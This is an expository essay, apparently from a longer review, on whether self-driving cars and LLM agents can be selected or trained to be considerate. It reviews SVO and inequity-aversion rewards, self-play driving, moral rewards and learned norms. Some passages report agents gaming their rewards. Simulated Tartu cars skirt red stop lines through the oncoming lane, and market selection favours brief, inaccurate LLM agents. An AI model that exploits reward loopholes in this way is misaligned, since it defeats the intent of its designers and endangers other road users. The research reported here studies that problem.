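*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this problem. Its 20 agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve an arithmetic problem. New agents with reworded copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. In one market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, they paid for every token, a small unit of text, but not for mistakes, and accuracy fell from 37%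 to 10%. In the control, the program removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This change was not statistically significant, but it may mean that rewording alone makes instructions more thorough.

The agents did not know the payment rules, had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not have planned this. The second market did not pay for wrong answers, but accuracy fell because selection favoured brevity and agents that wrote less also tended to get the answer wrong. The experiment did not test altruism, but selection could reduce it in the same way. If cars that make quick journeys also tend to force their way into small gaps, selection for quick journeys would produce pushy cars even though nobody wanted them.

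Group size matters a lot when agents face a social dilemma. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each with an assistant whose strategy came from one of three language models. Users told their assistants to be either selfish or public-spirited, and tended to copy the model and instruction of peers who earned more. When assistants played in groups of 64, selfish instructions spread in all three games until only 9–19% of users had public-spirited ones. Total payoffs were only 4–23% of the way from the worst possible to the best.

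Groups of four did better. In one game, public-spirited users made up 40% of the population and total payoffs reached 65% of the scale. In another, the figures were 56% and 91%. In the remaining game, only 18% of users were public-spirited, but total payoffs still reached 57%. A small group is more likely to consist entirely of public-spirited assistants by chance, and such groups can do so well that other users copy them. This resembles Nowak's group selection, which also works better when groups are small.

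*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that newer models' tendency to cooperate survived selection among 12 agents, and noted an apparent conflict with results for hundreds of agents. The type of game, as well as the number of agents, may explain the difference. The 12 agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can respond to what the other did last. Willis and colleagues' agents saw only how many group members had cooperated, so they could not repay any particular member.

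A small population can also favour selfishness. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), models at a table had to reach a shared target through their contributions. Selection within a single table favoured the model that contributed least, because it ended up richer than its tablemates. In one setting, tables reached the target in 47% of games under this kind of selection, compared with 76% when the model was picked at random. Once the population had seven or eight agents, selection favoured a different model at moderate and high risk. But in *CoopEval* (2026), after mechanisms that support cooperation were added, such as contracts, selection for better-performing agents raised the frequency of cooperative outcomes to 90–100%. The effect of selection seems to depend on which behaviour the rules of the game make profitable.

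### A fleet of clones

Cars that run identical software resemble clones, which have a relatedness of 1. By Hamilton's rule, one of them should accept a 3-second delay whenever this saves another more than 3 seconds. But cars have no offspring. Their software gets copied when a company prefers one version to another or customers prefer one company to another, so selection depends on how each version looks to the people choosing.

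Suppose that half the cars in a town belong to one fleet and that no driver outside it ever lets anyone out. Each car has one chance to help a randomly chosen car and one chance to be helped. The fleet could follow any of three rules.

| The fleet's rule | Average gain for its own cars | Average gain for other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Help nobody | 0 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Help everyone | 1 second | 4 seconds |
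| Help only its own cars | 2.5 seconds | 0 seconds |

Helping everyone is best for the town, with an average gain of 2.5 seconds per car, compared with 1.25 if the fleet helps only its own cars. But a company that considers only its own journey times would choose to help only its own cars, and customers who compare companies by speed would reward it. A fleet that helps everyone will be 3 seconds slower per exchange than rivals that accept its help and give none, however large the fleet is.

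If the cars cannot recognise one another, the company can only have them help everyone or nobody. Helping everyone shortens the fleet's own journeys only if the fleet is more than 3/8 of the traffic. This is Hamilton's condition with the fleet's share of traffic in place of relatedness. If the cars can recognise one another, for example by radio, helping only one another shortens their journeys at any share. Biologists call this a green-beard effect, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. It would make a fleet's cars more helpful to one another but not to human drivers.

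A fleet does have one advantage over an individual driver, which is that other people meet it more often. Someone who passes the same company's taxis on her way to work every day is in effect meeting the same driver each time, and she can recognise the fleet by the markings on its cars. She is almost certain to meet it again and knows how it behaves, so Nowak's conditions for reciprocity would be easy to satisfy, provided that she returns the fleet's favours.

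### Who chooses, and what they choose

Vallinder and Hughes expect users and the organisations that develop and deploy AI systems to favour the agents that do their tasks best. Regulators also select among self-driving cars, since they can keep software off the road. We have to infer from each group's interests what it would select for.

Developers compare many versions before they release one, and in simulation they can measure how much a car delays other people. They have a commercial interest in avoiding crashes and making journeys quick and comfortable. They also have reason to reject versions that block streets, because these bring complaints and bad publicity. Developers have no such obvious reason to choose a courteous version that delays its passengers by 3 seconds and saves a stranger 8.

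Buyers and passengers notice the 3 seconds but not the 8. Some may care how their car treats other people, but a comparison of prices and journey times will not reflect this. Willis and colleagues' users are the closest simulated equivalent, because they copy whatever has worked well for others. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, which would slow such copying among car buyers. If a city has only two or three fleets, competition might also resemble the single table in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, because a company could gain by slowing its rivals as well as by speeding up its own cars.

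Regulators have a duty to everyone on the road, so they come closest to selecting for the group's return. They can refuse or withdraw permission for a bad version, which removes it from the population. But they have to rely on what they can count, and collisions are easier to count than courteous acts. An unmeasured trait could get worse, as with Pilgrim and colleagues' token market. A regulator that looked only at collisions might end up with cars that hesitate too much and hold up traffic.

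Some writers expect competition to make AI systems selfish, as natural selection often does with animals. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that selection by people who can see ahead is closer to domestication, in which breeders may favour docile and obedient animals. Engineers also make large changes at once and borrow ideas from competitors, while natural selection mostly works through small inherited variations. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people define fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *Reply to Boudry* that both sides regard uncontrolled evolution of AI as a serious threat but disagree about how close it is.

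As long as companies decide which versions of driving software to release, they select software much as breeders select animals. They can choose which traits to select for, but they won't necessarily choose kindness. A company that ranks versions by its own passengers' journey times will get cars that are good at shortening those journeys.

Like breeders, Wang and colleagues chose what to select for. Evolution set the weights in their reward networks, but the researchers decided that five players would share a network and that the group's total score would determine the network's fitness. When each agent had its own network and the groups were random, the same games and learning method produced little or no cooperation. In nature, a group's success affects selection only if groups grow, split and die out at different rates. Wang and colleagues made group success affect selection by choosing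 the fitness rule, and to that extent they designed the altruism.

Evolution still determined how much weight to give other players' gains and in what form, neither of which the researchers had specified. Wang and colleagues think designers cannot always anticipate this, because evolution produced different networks in Cleanup and Harvest. A car company could likewise count every road user's delay in the fitness measure and let selection determine how much weight a car should give to other people's time at a junction or in a merging lane. But it would first have to decide that other people's delay should count, and competition for passengers gives it little reason to do so.

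## Can concern for others be written into a car's objective?

A company that wants its cars to consider other people's delays has to express those delays as a number, because training works by increasing a numerical score. Psychologists and economists have long described how people weigh their own gains against other people's. Researchers have turned two of these descriptions into objectives for machines, so the company doesn't have to invent a formula.

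### From feelings to formulas

Social value orientation (SVO) is an angle that states how much weight an agent gives to another's payoff relative to its own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, use it to define a driver's utility, which is the quantity the driver tries to make as large as possible:

utility = cos(angle) × own payoff + sin(angle) × other's payoff

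At 0° the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so the driver is selfish. At 45° the two payoffs count equally, which psychologists call prosocial, and at 90° only the other person's payoff counts. At a negative angle the other person's gain counts as a loss, and a driver at −45° cares only about getting more than the other person. In the psychological research that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are selfish.

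The angle determines whether a driver lets someone out of a side road. If stopping delays her by 3 seconds and saves the other driver 8, she stops when 8 × sin(angle) is more than 3 × cos(angle), which is true for any angle above about 21°. A prosocial driver therefore lets the stranger out even if they will never meet again. This is Hamilton's condition with the tangent of the angle in place of relatedness.

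Economists have a different formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. It comes from Fehr and Schmidt, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for learning agents. For player i in a group of N players with payoffs r, the original version is:

utility of i = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

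Each sum runs over the other players, j. The number α sets how much it hurts to earn less than someone else, and β how much it hurts to earn more. Hughes and colleagues loosely describe these as envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt thought envy was the stronger of the two in most people, though the evidence is mixed.

The formula needs a change before a learning agent can use it, because the agent collects points at different moments from everyone else. A player who picks an apple now is not really richer than one who picked an apple a second ago. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave every player a running total, e, which fades with time:

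new e = γλ × old e + latest payoff

Here γλ is a number below 1 that shrinks the old total at every step. The agent's reward is its latest payoff minus the envy and guilt terms, which now compare running totals instead of single payoffs.

They tested this in Cleanup and Harvest, the two apple games for which Wang and colleagues later evolved their reward networks. Guilt helped most in Cleanup, where a player who eats while others clean receives the penalty at once, long before the water becomes too dirty for apples. Envy did not improve cooperation there. In Harvest, guilt helped a little when all five players had it, while envy helped much more, even when only one of the five had it. Players could fine one another with a beam, and the envious ones used it on those who took too much. This made the group better off, although it would be odd to call envy concern for others.

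Hughes and colleagues report that rewarding every agent for the group's total works poorly because of the "lazy agent problem", in which an agent rewarded for what others achieve can score well without learning to do anything useful.

### Two considerate drivers on a narrow road

Suppose two drivers at 45° meet on the narrow road, with b = 10 and c = 3 as before. Each in effect adds the two payoffs. To both drivers, a crash is worth 0, one going through while the other swerves is worth 17, and both swerving is worth 14.

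Each driver does better to swerve if the other is sure to go straight (17 instead of 0), and to go straight if the other is sure to swerve (17 instead of 14). There are still two stable outcomes, each with one driver swerving and the other going straight, and concern for the other does not determine which driver swerves.

If neither driver can tell what the other will do, both again have to choose at random between going straight and swerving. When the other driver goes straight with probability p, going straight is worth 17 × (1 − p) on average and swerving is worth 17p + 14 × (1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.15, half the probability for selfish drivers. The table shows the results when two drivers with the same angle meet in this way.

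| Angle of both drivers | Each goes straight | They crash | Both swerve | Average payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45° (competitive) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 0° (selfish) | 30% | 9% | 49% | 7 |
| 45° (prosocial) | 15% | 2.25% | 72.25% | 7.2 |
| 90° (altruistic) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 7 |

When drivers care about each other's payoff as much as their own, they collide three-quarters less often, but they are more likely to both wait. Exactly one driver gives way in only 25.5% of meetings, down from 42% for selfish drivers. Their payoff of 7.2 is still well below the 8.5 they would get by taking turns. Two pure altruists never crash, but each waits for the other, so they get 7, no better than selfish drivers.

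At 45°, however, each driver values the outcome at 17 whichever of them gets through, so neither has a reason to bluff by speeding up or pretending not to have seen the other car. Their problem is now much like choosing which side of the road to drive on. They will gladly follow the slope rule, or any other rule that both can see, whereas a selfish driver would prefer a rule that favoured her.

A difference in angle can also determine who yields. If an altruist meets a selfish driver and each knows the other's angle, the altruist swerves, the selfish driver goes through, and the total is 17. But the altruist gets the 7 every time, and this doesn't help two cars from one fleet that share the same angle.

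With some settings, drivers who follow the fairness formula do as badly as the competitive pair in the table. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. On the narrow road, a driver with those values who swerves while the other goes straight scores 7 − 5 × 3, or −8. A crash scores 0, because both drivers get nothing and are therefore equal, so she prefers to crash. Two such drivers both go straight. This result depends partly on the crash payoff being zero, since at −990 she would swerve, but the example shows that settings that work in one game can be dangerous in another.

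Keeping a running total of payoffs can help these drivers if they have met before. Suppose one got 10 yesterday and the other got 7, and each total has since shrunk by a tenth. The driver who yielded is now 2.7 behind. Yielding again would put him 5.7 behind, which at α = 5 is worse for him than a crash. The driver who went first loses little by letting him catch up. So he goes this time, she waits, and they take turns. But each driver must remember the other car and know what payoff it got.

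### What the early driving studies did

Schwarting and colleagues first used the SVO formula to predict how human drivers would move. They learned what drivers value from recordings of 92 merges on US Highway 101. For each driver, their program then predicted the paths that people with different SVO angles would take, and picked the angle whose path was closest to the real one. It could update this estimate as the merge went on.

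They compared the predictions with those of a simple model in which each driver treats the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Letting the drivers respond to one another, but with all of them selfish, reduced the squared error in position by 5%. Giving each driver the single angle that best fitted the whole merge reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. A car therefore predicts other drivers less accurately if it assumes they are selfish, so it is useful to model their concern for others even if the car's own objective includes no such concern.

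It is less clear that the angle measures concern for others. In one merge, the driver already in the lane looked selfish at first, became prosocial when he dropped back to open a gap, and turned selfish again once the other car was in. A person's regard for strangers is unlikely to change twice in a few seconds. He may have dropped back because he feared a collision or decided the space wasn't worth contesting. Merging drivers also scored as more competitive than other drivers, by a statistically significant margin, but a driver whose lane is about to end has to be pushy whatever her character.

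The same formula can also steer the self-driving car. In simulation, Schwarting and colleagues had a self-driving car turn left across oncoming traffic. It correctly predicted that two selfish cars would keep coming and that a third, altruistic one would slow down, and it turned in the gap. In a simulated merge, the car's estimate of the other driver's angle quickly settled on the true value of 80°, but only after the two cars began to affect each other. The simulated drivers followed the formula, so these tests show that the method works when its model of people is right.

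Sun and colleagues measured concern differently in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018). Their car is penalised whenever its behaviour makes things worse for another driver, but it isn't required to improve a stranger's journey. In their simulations, courteous cars left more space when they merged in front of a person. Adding the courtesy term also helped to explain how real drivers behave. The size of the penalty, though, depends on which alternative the car's behaviour is compared with. If a car in a long queue drives past a side road, it delays the waiting driver only by the time one car takes to pass, compared with never having been there, but by the full 8 seconds compared with stopping to let him out.

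*Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi et al., 2021) puts the SVO angle directly into the reward function. Its method, SymCoDrive, trains cars through simulated experience alone, without a separate model of how human drivers will react. The altruistic cars made traffic safer and smoother, but too much altruism worsened the flow, much as two pure altruists get in each other's way on the narrow road. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, by the same group, compares selfish and altruistic cars at a simulated highway merge. The altruistic cars learned to work together and to influence the human-driven cars around them, and more vehicles merged successfully than with selfish cars.

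These experiments support the idea that a single number can make a learning car more considerate, at least towards the simulated people it trained with. They date from 2018 to 2022, and in some of the most ambitious recent work, cars yield without being given any concern for others.

### Cars that practise on copies of themselves

In self-play, an agent practises against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple applied this to traffic in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world, all controlled by the same neural network. The network was trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated travel, about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days and without any recordings of human drivers.

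The reward encouraged agents to reach their goals and stay in lane, and penalised collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations and jerky driving. Each agent received its own random weights for these terms, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against traffic. An agent knew its own weights but not those of other agents, so it could not count on the car in front to behave well.

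None of the incentives in that description rewards an agent for another driver's progress, yet the agents learned to take turns merging. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the agents drove out of their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion, they could merge, though those in the leftmost lane usually failed. After 100 billion, all of them got through reliably. In another test, the car turned left if the oncoming driver yielded and otherwise gave way. A selfish driver in a game of chicken would do the same. At this scale, the agents apparently learned to use small differences in position and speed to predict who would go.

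The policy outscored specialised programs on three standard tests of simulated driving. With every agent set to put safety first, it averaged over 3 million km between incidents. That figure comes from a simulator in which every agent ran the same policy, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about real roads would require further work.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of cases. When they hid the line from the cars, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

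So the cars had learned a way to settle who goes first that had little to do with the law. This is harmless as long as they meet only one another, but a human driver on the main road would expect to go first, and one on the side road would learn that she could often pull out in front of these cars. The Tartu cars received no penalty for crossing the line without yielding, partly because Sisask and colleagues had not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car had yielded. Their network was also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less experience, so some of the faults may disappear with scale.

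Other faults look more like the narrow-road case. On a standard test course, the car sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. The car and the oncoming vehicle braked in time, but then neither moved. Both avoided the crash, which had a large penalty, but nothing determined which should back up.

The Tartu experiment also shows that one careless driver can make a collision much more likely. Each agent's penalty for a collision was set at random between 0 and 1. Pairs in which at least one car had a penalty below 0.1 made up about 19% of all pairs but accounted for 49% of collisions. The other driver's caution made little difference. A fleet of considerate cars may therefore improve safety less than its size would suggest if it shares the road with drivers who care little about avoiding a crash.

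Human data can bring such cars closer to local habits. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that self-play can produce "alien" conventions, such as driving in reverse if the reward does not forbid it. They used a simple reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They then trained a second network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the self-play policy for departing from what this network would do.

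In tests on 10,000 recorded scenes, the policy with human data caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for the plain policy. In one example, the plain policy drove through a narrow gap, while the one with human data waited for the others to pass. But the policy with human data also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%, and its overall score barely changed, so the gain is more in how it treats other road users than in its driving generally.

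A network trained to imitate human drivers has no formula for concern. It copies how they yield, which reflects some mixture of kindness, custom and fear of fines. This helps if the aim is to match human behaviour, because nobody has to work out how much each motive contributes. But the network also copies drivers' failures to yield, and its makers can't identify a number that sets how considerate the car is.

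Researchers are still divided over how much human data cars need. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to reward cars for behaving like people, because cars that simply maximise their rewards may be unpredictable and unable to coordinate safely with humans. *SHRED* (2026) uses no human demonstrations, but gives drivers, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards and ways of moving. In industry, PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says in a description of its own product that its software also uses self-play to rehearse difficult encounters, and that a separate safety layer checks each planned path before the truck follows it.

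### Moral rewards for language-model agents

Researchers can write a moral principle into the reward used to train a language model and then test whether the model applies it to games it has not played. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing.

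One version of the model received its own points as its reward and learned to defect. A "utilitarian" version received the sum of both players' points, which is the SVO formula at 45°, and learned to cooperate with an opponent who played tit-for-tat. A "deontological" version, named after the view that morality means following rules, lost 3 points whenever it defected against a player who had just cooperated. It soon stopped doing so almost entirely and learned to cooperate in general, although its rule allowed it to defect against a defector.

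In this game, concern for the other player is enough to make cooperation the better choice, whatever the other player does. If a player counts both players' points equally, cooperating gives her 6 rather than 4 against a cooperator, and 4 rather than 2 against a defector. Cooperation is also better at any other angle between about 18° and 90°. In Chicken, however, the best move depends on what the other driver does.

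The difference matters when a model trained on one game plays another. Tennant and colleagues tested their models on chicken and three other games, with the moves renamed. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly every time, regardless of the payoffs or what its opponent had done. This worked well in chicken against an opponent who moved at random, but badly in a game where the group does best if both players defect. The model seems to have learned to cooperate rather than to work out what is best for everyone, so two such agents on the narrow road would both swerve.

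Training could also partly undo earlier selfishness. Models that were rewarded for their own points in the first half of training, then given a moral reward in the second half, ended up behaving much like those given the moral reward throughout. This suggests that a company could make an existing agent more considerate without retraining it from scratch, although the result comes from a very small model and simple games.

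*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to show that the model learned a general principle. Another of Tennant and colleagues' results supports this doubt. When they kept the names of the two moves from training but swapped their meanings, the model's behaviour changed, so it had partly learned to favour a word. But the models kept broadly the same policy when the moves were given new names, which memorising the old names alone would not explain.

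Language models also differ in how much they cooperate before anyone gives them a moral reward. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were fairly cooperative in a morally charged prisoner's dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B mostly defected no matter whom they played. Newer models have since replaced all four, but a moral reward still adjusts dispositions a model already has, so the same reward may have different effects on different models.

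### What a considerate car has to guess

Any formula that includes another person's payoff needs a value for that payoff, which a car on the road can only estimate. Hughes and colleagues let their agents see one another's running payoff totals. Tennant and colleagues point out that the utilitarian reward needs the other player's payoff or a reliable estimate of it. Their rule-based reward needs only the other player's last move.

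The designer faces much of this difficulty before the car goes on the road. In a simulator, the designer decides what every driver gains and can calculate rewards from those figures. The trained car then needs only what it can see, such as how long the queue is and how fast it is moving. Rough figures may be good enough. Suppose that half of the drivers waiting at side roads would save 2 seconds and half would save 14, and that stopping always delays the car by 3 seconds. A car that cannot tell these drivers apart and always stops produces an average net gain of 5 seconds per encounter. If it could tell them apart and stopped only for those who save 14 seconds, the average would be 5.5 seconds.

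An average that is wrong for everyone would do more damage. A designer who assumes that stopping inconveniences cyclists as little as it does drivers may train a car that cuts cyclists off at every junction in the city.

A reward can also have loopholes. The Tartu cars lost points for crossing a red stop line, and some learned to go around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues found this detour in about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they examined. A car given a bonus each time it yields could similarly collect it by stopping for people who would rather it kept moving. The SVO formula is less open to this problem because it counts the other driver's gain, so stopping for no reason earns nothing.

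The simulated people are a harder problem to solve. Cornelisse and colleagues tested their car mainly against recordings, which follow the same path whatever the car does. If the car holds back to let someone in, the recorded driver will not take the gap unless she happened to move that way in real life. Such a test can detect when a car barges in but can hardly reward it for being generous. They also used a simple rule-based driver that keeps a safe distance from the car in front, which reacts to other cars but does not return courtesy.

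Developers can argue that varied simulated drivers make up for unrealistic ones. Gigaflow's agents had to cope with cautious, reckless and wrong-way drivers, and the resulting policy did well in several kinds of simulated traffic that it had not trained with. This is a good reason to expect the policy to handle odd behaviour. But it doesn't show whether people will thank, ignore or exploit a courteous car, because none of the simulated drivers could change their habits after repeated encounters with it.

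### Who sets the angle?

Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the angle "can be specified as user input" or change with the situation, for instance by becoming more competitive during a merge. Gigaflow shows that this kind of adjustment is feasible. Its network takes the reward weights as an input, so an engineer can make a trained car more or less likely to run red lights without retraining it. A weight on other people's time could presumably work the same way.

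If owners can set the angle themselves, they face a social dilemma, for the same reason that courtesy at side roads would die out if people copied the quickest drivers. Other cars still let out a car set to 0°, but that car no longer loses 3 seconds for anyone else, so every owner is tempted to choose 0°.

People's stated preferences fit this pattern when the stakes are high. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked participants in six online studies about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Participants approved of such cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in a car that always protected its passengers. They also disapproved of making the self-sacrificing cars compulsory, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a rule could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption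 of safer cars.

In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), De Melo, Marsella and Gratch found that participants who programmed a vehicle in advance cooperated more in social dilemmas on the road than those who made decisions as they drove. They attribute this to the immediate selfish reward being less prominent to someone writing a general rule. For example, an owner choosing a setting at home isn't running late or being honked at by the driver behind.

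The two findings are compatible. Giving way delays a passenger by a few seconds, which is closer to the small sacrifices in de Melo and colleagues' experiments than to sacrificing the passenger's life. Their participants may also have been more generous than car buyers would be, since they were not comparing companies' journey times. A good default setting would probably help, because many owners would not change it. A robotaxi usually has no owner aboard, so the company makes the choice.

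A regulator could require every fleet to use a minimum angle, so that no company lost customers by making its cars considerate. It would have to check the cars' behaviour as well as the number in the reward function, because the Tartu cars showed that the number can be a poor guide to behaviour. The opposition that Bonnefon and colleagues found might not apply to such a rule, because they asked people about giving up their lives, and this rule would delay them by about 3 seconds at a side road.

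## Can artificial agents learn norms and enforce them on one another?

A regulator would have to inspect cars to enforce a minimum angle, but people enforce many rules on one another with just a horn or a glare. If artificial agents could do the same, a car might yield because the cars around it would leave it worse off for pushing in, even if its objective gave no weight to anyone else's delay. The agents would have to work out what the rule is, and some would have to enforce it even though doing so put them at a disadvantage.

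### Who pays to punish?

Economists study this cost with public-goods games. Suppose four players start with 20 units each and can put any number into a common pot, where every unit pays 0.4 to each player. A player who contributes a unit gets back only 0.4, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If all four contribute nothing, they end with 20 each, compared with 32 each if they all contribute everything. Suppose the players can then see what everyone contributed, and each can pay 1 unit to take 3 away from another player. A selfish player who won't meet the others again would never do this, because it brings nothing back.

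In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), Fehr and Gächter found that people punished free riders heavily, although they paid to do so and gained nothing material. The further a player fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished him. In one experiment, contributions fell over six rounds without punishment, then rose quickly over six rounds with it. They rose even when new groups formed every round, so that a punisher could only improve how a free rider treated other people. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter argue that such punishment helps to explain why strangers cooperate when kinship, repayment and reputation give them little reason to, as in city traffic.

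Punishment of this kind is a form of altruism, so it is vulnerable to free-riding. Someone who contributes to the pot but leaves the punishing to others does better than someone who does both. On the road, a driver who honks at a queue-jumper risks an argument, while everyone else in the queue benefits without taking that risk.

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated players who could break a norm for their own gain but might be seen doing it. According to *Axelrod's metanorms models*, there were 20 players, each with boldness and vengefulness levels from 0 to 7, for 64 possible strategies. Bold players broke the norm even when somebody was likely to notice. Vengeful players punished the violations they saw, at a loss to themselves. More successful players left more copies of themselves. Under these rules the norm became only partly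 established.

Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which players could also punish anyone who saw a violation and let it pass. With the payoffs in the public-goods example, a witness who stays silent saves 1 unit but loses 3 if somebody punishes her silence. She therefore does better on average by punishing the violator if the chance that her silence would be punished is more than one in three. Axelrod avoided an endless series of further punishments, for those who fail to punish silent witnesses and so on, by having the same vengefulness govern both kinds of punishment, so a player inclined to punish cheats was equally inclined to punish bystanders.

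With the metanorm, the simulated players became vengeful and timid, and the norm held. But Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the model in *Appearances can be deceiving* and could get the opposite results by running it for longer, slightly changing some parameters or replacing arbitrary assumptions. Metanorms are a possible solution, but the simulation is poor evidence that they work reliably. People do have metanorms, and *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that these vary a good deal between societies. People therefore presumably have to learn how to enforce norms as well as obey them.

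### Give-way rules that need no punisher

A norm about who goes first at a junction is easier to maintain, because a driver who ignores it may crash. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) used this fact to find traffic rules for a simulated crossroads without choosing any beforehand.

Their program monitors cars driving around a grid of 7 by 7 cells. When two cars collide, it goes back one step, records what each car could detect, and treats that situation as a game. It then creates four candidate rules: never give way, give way to the car on the right, give way to the car on the left, and always give way. It assigns each rule to a quarter of the cars, tracks how well each rule performs, and increases the share of cars using the more successful ones. A car scores 1 if it gets through, 0.7 if it stops and avoids a crash, and 0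 if it collides, which are the payoffs of the narrow road divided by ten.

Morales and colleagues work through a case with only two of the rules, in which half of the cars never give way and the other half give way to the right. A car that never gives way scores only when it is on the right and the car on its left gives way. A car that gives way to the right scores 0.7 whenever it is on the left, and 1 when it is on the right and meets another car with the same rule. The fitness of never giving way is 0.25 and that of giving way to the right is 0.6, so the share of cars that give way to the right grows from 50% to about 59% in the next generation.

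In 1,000 simulations, the cars took an average of 54 rounds to settle on a full set of rules. Where one car had to stop for another, they settled on giving way to the right 49% of the time and to the left 51% of the time. Both rules prevented every collision in those situations. Like the slope rule, they also divide the burden of stopping evenly among cars that come from the left as often as from the right. To test whether the rules would last, Morales and colleagues ran 100 more simulations in which they introduced cars with random alternative rules in every round, and the original rules prevailed in all 100.

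The even split between right and left matters if two companies train their cars separately. Suppose one fleet learns to give way to cars on the right and the other to cars on the left. Each rule works within its own fleet, but not when cars from the two fleets meet at such a junction. If the first fleet's car is on the left, both cars stop, and if it is on the right, neither stops and they collide. Human drivers in most places have already chosen a side, so a fleet has to learn the local rule, and practice among its own cars would find it only about half the time.

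The result also depends on how much the cars dislike stopping. When Morales and colleagues gave stopping the same low value as crashing, the cars settled on never giving way and didn't avoid any collisions. When stopping was worth as much as getting through, the cars all gave way to one another and waited indefinitely, like the pure altruists on the narrow road.

In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) let cars discover rules through learning instead of choosing them from a list. They trained simulated drivers to reach their destinations quickly without colliding, and seven kinds of social driving behaviour emerged, including keeping to lanes and obeying traffic signals. Crowded roads and unreliable perception were crucial to this result. The finding about perception makes sense if a rule substitutes for information. A driver who sees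 other cars badly needs the traffic light to predict what they will do, while one who could see them all perfectly might cross the junction whatever the colour of the light.

These cars never punished one another. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that, without punishment, their method can find only rules that serve each car's own interests, and they suggest adding sanctions to overcome this limitation. For example, the practice of letting strangers out of side roads would never spread in their simulation.

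### Poisonous berries and silly rules

A rule against something tempting needs enforcement. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) tested whether learning agents could learn to enforce such a rule. Eight players at a time, from a population of 12, moved around a field with 24 kinds of berry. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after a player ate it, the value of every later berry fell to 1 point for that player. By then the player had usually eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which kind was poisonous.

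Players could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. Some populations had a taboo on eating the poisonous berry. Anyone who ate it changed colour in the other players' view, and a player who hit a marked offender received 35 points. The shooter then gained 15 points overall, the offender lost 35, and the group lost 20. If the target was innocent, the group lost 55.

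The populations learned to avoid the poison only when they had a taboo, and they learned in stages. They first stopped shooting innocent players, then became good at hitting marked ones, and finally learned to leave the forbidden berry alone. A player could avoid the poison without understanding it, because a beam hit soon after the player ate the berry and the illness came much later. Traffic has rules like this too. A driver may park in front of a fire hydrant for years without seeing any harm, but she will notice an angry neighbour the same day.

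Some populations also had a second taboo, on a harmless berry, which Köster and colleagues call a silly rule. It doubled the number of forbidden berries, so there were more offences and more punishment at first. Surprisingly, these populations later broke the taboos less often than populations with only the useful rule, and they spent less time poisoned. Unlike some populations with one taboo, they did not relapse into shooting innocent players. The extra rule apparently gave the agents more practice at recognising and punishing offenders, and this skill carried over to the useful rule.

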